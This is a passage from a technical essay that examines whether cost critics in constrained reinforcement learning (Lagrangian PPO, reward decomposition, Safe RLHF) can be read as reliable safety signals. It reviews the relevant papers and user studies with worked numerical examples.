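2. The estimate is accurate in the states where someone reads it.
3. The estimate does not mix cost with reward.
4. The estimate bears on what the agent does.

Standard Lagrangian PPO keeps reward out of the cost estimate, unlike a single critic that mixes reward and cost. Cost critics can rank states usefully, but their values tend to be too low, and the critic from an ordinary Lagrangian PPO run seems to be untested as an alarm.

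The fourth premise matters for concluding that the agent avoids a hazard because of its cost, and will therefore keep avoiding it when circumstances change. Forecasting cost doesn't require this premise, because a forecast can be useful without influencing what it predicts.

### Whether the cost captures the harm

Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function, because a designer can get either wrong just as easily. A hand-written cost function might leave out a kind of unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage one. For example, if a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in contact with a vase, smashing through the vase may incur a lower total cost than brushing slowly past it.

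Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, so nobody has to write the cost by hand. They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn, because the separation gives algorithms useful structure to exploit. Algorithms that exploit a problem's structure usually need less data, because they search a narrower range of solutions.

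The point about learned costs is correct, but it only partly answers the objection, because a learned cost can be wrong in the same ways as a learned reward. The other conjecture, that costs are easier to reuse across tasks, is plausible for a rule against striking people, but other prohibitions depend heavily on the task. A grip that is safe for lifting boxes could injure a patient, and a rule against cutting people would prevent a surgical robot from operating.

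The main difficulty for an observer is that the critic's output doesn't show when the cost function omits a hazard. If the function omits moving obstacles, a perfectly accurate critic will output 0 while the robot drives into one. The walking robot's foot scuffs are a real example of an omitted hazard. A reading of 0 therefore means only that the critic predicts none of the harms the designer listed. More training cannot correct this, so someone has to compare the cost with an independent record of harm, for instance by reviewing a sample of episodes in which the measured cost was zero.

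### One critic for each hazard

Even a complete list of harms can become hard to read once the designer adds them together. Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 for brushing a shelf and 1 for striking a person. Leaving discounting aside, a single critic gives the same output in these two situations:

| | Expected shelf contacts | Expected contacts with people | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
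| Narrow aisle | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Aisle with a worker in it | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

An operator would want to stop the robot only in the second aisle.

Giving collisions with people a weight of 100 would make the policy more careful but the estimate harder to read. An output of 2 could then mean two shelf contacts or a 2% chance of striking a person.

Since a CMDP can have several costs, the designer can train a critic for each one. For a fixed policy and a shared discount factor, the expected total splits exactly:

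V_C(s) = V_shelf(s) + V_person(s)

Separate critics keep each estimate in the unit of its cost and show which hazard the expected cost comes from. The designer can also set a cost budget of 25 for shelves and 0 for people, each with its own Lagrange multiplier.

The identity holds only if the combined cost is the sum of the separate costs, which isn't the case for Safety Gym's default signal. If a robot enters a hazard circle and hits a vase on the same step, the two separate costs add up to 2 but the combined cost is 1.

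A reading near 0 from the critic for people could reflect either a low risk to people or too little training data, because splitting the cost does not add data about rare hazards. To tell which, an observer would need to know how many contacts of each kind the critic had learned from.

### A trained policy acts without its critic

After training, a Lagrangian PPO agent normally acts using only its policy network, which takes an observation and outputs probabilities over actions. Neither critic affects its choice of action, so deleting the cost critic or adding 100 to all its outputs would not change the agent's behavior.

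During training, the critic's cost advantages made some actions less likely. The finished policy is the result of many such updates, which also depended on the reward and a changing λ. The final critic estimates the cost of that policy but doesn't show how training produced it. A robot might still avoid a doorway because the critic overestimated the doorway's cost early in training, even if the critic has since corrected the estimate.

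A robot may also avoid a hazard for reasons unrelated to cost. Suppose it steers around a pillar, and the cost critic gives a high Q_C for driving into it. Hitting the pillar also wastes time, so a robot trained on reward alone might steer around it too, and the high Q_C doesn't establish that the robot avoids the pillar because of the cost. If clipping the pillar became the quickest route to the goal, a robot that had avoided it only to save time would no longer steer around it.

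Other systems consult a critic before each decision. The option-shielding method of Ascari and colleagues multiplies the policy's probability for each manoeuvre by the critic's estimate that the manoeuvre is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

Π⁺(o | s) = P(safe | s, o) · Π(o | s) / sum over all options of the same product

Suppose the policy would drive straight ahead with a probability of 80% and take a detour with a probability of 20%, and the critic rates these manoeuvres 10% and 90% safe. Multiplying each probability by its safety rating gives 0.08 and 0.18, so after normalisation the car drives straight ahead 31% of the time and takes the detour 69% of the time. The estimate changes the agent's behaviour here, but only relative safety matters. If both manoeuvres were rated 10% safe, the probabilities would stay at 80% and 20%, and the car would still carry out one of them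 despite the low ratings.

Ju and colleagues use their receding-horizon critic in a filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible. Leaving out an allowance for uncertainty, the filter requires

h(next state) ≥ h(current state) − η(h(current state) − m)

where h is the critic's safety value, m is a safety margin and η is a positive constant. With m = 1 and η = 0.1, a robot at h = 3 may fall to 2.8 on the next step, while a robot at h = 1 may not fall at all. A log of the filter's corrections would show when the critic had altered an action.

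The filter runs during both training and deployment, and an extra term in the training loss trains the policy to need fewer corrections. As the policy improves, more of the safe behaviour comes from the policy network, and the log shows less of the critic's influence. Even when the filter intervenes, the critic explains only the correction, not the policy's original choice of action.

### Tests by intervention

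A critic that does not control the agent may still respond to the same hazards as the policy does. To find out, a researcher could save a simulator state with a hazard ahead of the robot, move the hazard half a metre to one side, and compare both networks' outputs before and after:

| | The action changes | The action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The estimate changes** | Both networks respond to the hazard | The critic registers a danger that the policy does not react to |
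| **The estimate stays the same** | The policy responds to something the critic misses, or to the hazard's effect on reward | Neither network responds, perhaps because the hazard is too far away |

The top right case is the most worrying for an operator because the robot may keep moving towards a hazard that the critic has detected.

As a control, the researcher should replace the hazard with a harmless object of the same size, because a robot that swerves equally for both is probably avoiding obstacles in general. The new layouts should also resemble the training layouts, since both networks can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Running the policy many times from each state would show whether the estimate changes by the right amount. If moving the hazard reduces the true cost from 4 to 1 and the estimate from 2 to 0.5, the estimate moves in the right direction but only half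 as far as it should.

If the critic and policy networks both respond to the hazard, they could have learned about it separately from the same data, so the result does not show that the critic caused the action. At most, the result could support using the critic as a stand-in for what the policy responds to in states like those tested.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran something close to the critic's half of this test in a simple strategy game. They removed tanks, turned friends into enemies, changed the size and type of buildings, and altered each object's health by 30%. They measured how much each of the agent's value estimates changed and showed the results as heat maps. The agent chose its actions from those estimates, so it had no separate policy network to test.

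Grushin and colleagues intervene on the actions instead. They define the true criticality of a moment as the expected loss of discounted reward when random actions replace the policy's for the next n steps. To measure it, they run the policy forward from a saved state, repeat the run many times with n random actions at the start, and subtract the average reward of the repeats from the reward of the original run. They stop each run after h steps, which leaves out a share of the loss that they estimate at γ^h. At γ = 0.99, running for 459 steps keeps this share below 1%.

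These repeated simulations are too slow for live monitoring. Grushin and colleagues therefore use a measure that is quick to compute, such as the gap between the policy's highest and lowest action probabilities, and convert it into a safety margin using simulation data. The margin is the number of random actions the agent could take while its expected loss stays, with high confidence, within a chosen tolerance. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of one agent's losses.

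The same procedure would work with cost in place of reward, and it would show where safety depends on the choice of action, which a cost critic does not. Beside the corridor's hazard, the careful policy has an expected cost of only 0.01, but replacing its choice with a random one between the two actions would raise the expected cost to 0.5. The cost criticality there is the difference, 0.49. In an empty part of the corridor it would be 0, whereas a cost critic gives low readings in both places.

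### Reward decomposition

Cost critics come closer to explaining an agent's choices when the agent chooses actions by comparing value estimates. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) splits the reward into named types and learns an action-value for each. The agent adds these values and usually takes the action with the highest total, so the separate values determine its choice.

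To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, they subtract the second action's values from the first's, type by type. Suppose a car prefers braking to driving on, with these differences:

| Reward type | Advantage of braking |
|---|---|
| Crash penalty | +6 |
| Comfort | +1 |
| Travel time | −3 |
| Fuel | −1 |

Braking is better by 3 overall. When there are many types, a full list is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 4, and the advantage from the crash penalty alone outweighs them.

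An agent that always picked the action with the highest Q_r − λQ_c would allow the same kind of explanation, with λ times the cost difference as one of the entries. The policy network in Lagrangian PPO can assign a higher probability to an action that its critics rank lower, so the calculation would explain only the critics' ranking.

The components also have to describe the policy the agent follows. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each component as if the agent will maximise that component alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a grid world containing gold and treasure, where collecting the treasure ends the episode. An HRA agent stood next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The gold component valued actions as if the agent would later collect the gold, and the treasure component as if it would later collect the treasure, so waiting appeared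 better than ending the episode.

This error would make the estimates of per-hazard cost critics too low. Suppose a robot can pass on the left and touch a shelf, or on the right and touch a cone. A shelf critic trained as if the robot will always avoid shelves outputs 0, and so does a cone critic trained as if it will always avoid cones, although the robot is certain to touch one of them. Juozapaitis and colleagues correct the error by evaluating every component for the action with the highest total, and prove that this converges to the right values when the algorithm stores them in a table. An on-policy cost critic avoids the problem because it learns from what the agent did.

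The second experiment by Juozapaitis and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a rocket. The game's designers had added shaping rewards, small bonuses and penalties that speed up learning, for example by rewarding the agent for approaching the landing pad or descending slowly. Agents trained with two of the methods learned to land safely and consistently. But the shaping rewards accounted for almost all of their decisions, even near the ground, where the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. The agents landed safely mostly for reasons other than the component that represented safety, as could also happen with the pillar.

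The decomposition also exposed a training fault. HRA gave large positive estimates for some penalties, which can never be positive, and Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser. Cost critics can be checked in a similar way. If costs are never negative, a clearly negative estimate must be wrong.

### What people learn from separate estimates

Anderson and colleagues tested whether such displays help people who are not AI experts. They divided 124 participants into four groups, which saw either bars for the agent's expected rewards of each type, the heat maps, both, or neither. Participants predicted the agent's choice at 14 points in the strategy game and, at the end, described how it made decisions.

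Participants who saw bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who did not. Of the individual groups, only the one with both displays did significantly better than the group with neither. Participants' predictions did not become more accurate over the session, and at three decision points the group with both displays predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Some participants found the amount of information confusing.

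The study also includes a safety estimate that misdescribes the final agent. The bars often showed heavy expected losses from damaging friendly units, even for attacks on enemies. Yet the trained agent seemed never to attack a friend when it had an alternative. It had learned its values while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friends at random, and the estimates still included that risk after exploration stopped. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". Only eight participants noticed it, and all eight had seen the bars.

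*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies, with 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for Pacman. The agents were trained with different priorities, which participants had to rank. Reward decomposition bars improved the rankings in both studies. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, success rates were 44% and 55% in the two groups with bars, compared with 18% and 26% in the two groups that watched videos without them. Participants' confidence and satisfaction did not rise to match, so confidence in a display is a poor guide to how much it has helped.

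These results are weaker evidence for cost critics than they might appear. The task was to identify the agents' priorities, which the bars display almost directly, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the bars. Their agents used HRA, so the bars may not have matched the rewards that the agents later collected. In the driving game, a crash deducted 3 points and ended the episode, but the three bars represented speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. No participant saw a separate estimate of crash risk. Neither study tested whether people can use a cost estimate to decide when to stop an agent.

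Later work has extended reward decomposition more than it has tested its use as a safety signal. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) notes that earlier studies had shown the method's benefits on toy problems and Atari games, and applies it to a robot arm and a flying agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several papers that combine it with other kinds of explanation. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code of a reward function so that it returns named components. A designer could check that these components add up to the original reward at every recorded step, but a person would still have to judge whether the names are accurate.

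### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same separation to language models, but learns the cost from human judgements instead of writing it by hand. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score highly on it. *Safe RLHF* had annotators rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings.

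Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, which gives the cost model's sign a meaning. Let s be +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. For a pair in which w is the more harmful response and l the less harmful, the cost model C minimises

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w C(w)) − log σ(s_l C(l))

where σ converts a score into a probability. The first term puts the responses in the right order. The other two push harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below it, so 0 marks the boundary between unsafe and safe. A score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the response is harmful, and a score of −2 to 12%. These probabilities are the model's own and may be badly calibrated. In tests on data from all three rounds of training, the sign matched the annotators' label about 86% of the time.

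In Safe RLHF, the cost model plays the role of the cost function because it scores a finished response. A cost critic would predict that score while the response is still incomplete. Even if 0 is a meaningful boundary for the cost model, it may not be one for the critic. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, adds a term to both reward and cost that depends on how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. A critic that learns this adjusted cost estimates that term as well as harm, so 0 no longer marks the safety boundary.

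Dai and colleagues' results give some support to the conjecture that separate specifications are easier to learn. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The improvement is modest. Annotators still disagreed about which response was safer in about a third of comparisons, and that disagreement limits how clear the cost model can be.

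The cost score combines 14 categories of harm. Annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of them, so a positive score does not show whether the problem is, say, privacy or violence. Training a separate model for each category would restore that information, but only if the annotators recorded which categories applied.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to score at or below 0. Because this is hard to enforce, they constrained the average instead:

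E[C] + d ≤ 0

Here d is an adjustable margin rather than a budget. As in Lagrangian PPO, λ rises when the measured average is too high. *Safe RLHF-V* estimates the average from recent cost-model scores and gives the update as

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ_C

where J_C is the measured excess and α is a learning rate. With α = 0.1, λ = 1 and an excess of 2, λ rises to 1.22. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above 0.

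Responses that score above 0 are classed as harmful, but the average score doesn't show how many there are. If nine responses score −1 and one scores +9, the average is 0 and 10% are classed as harmful. If nine score +1 and one scores −9, the average is still 0, but 90% are classed as harmful. An observer should therefore look at the share of scores above 0 as well as the average that controls λ.

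After three rounds of the method, annotators judged 2.45% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08% for the original model. The multiplier does not account for the whole drop, because each round also used new data, and from the second round researchers searched for prompts that caused failures. They tested the multiplier more directly by comparing the adaptive λ with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either harmlessness or helpfulness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive λ, as judged by GPT-4.

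Later papers mostly change the constraint or how training enforces it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) applies the boundary to individual responses, defining a prompt and response as safe only if their score is at most 0. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adaptive multiplier. This proposal need not conflict with Dai and colleagues' results, because a fixed penalty that applies only above the threshold would behave differently from a fixed weight on every score.

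*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three further variants. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO (2025) optimizes the constrained objective through supervised learning. Unlike a limit on the average, a limit on the distribution could distinguish the two sets of ten responses above.

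All three variants train the language model's weights, so the finished model can write a response without using the cost model, much as a trained robot acts without its critic. A high score on a response shows that the cost model rates it as harmful, but not that the language model used that rating while writing. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model responds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text, so the trade-off directly affects what the model writes.
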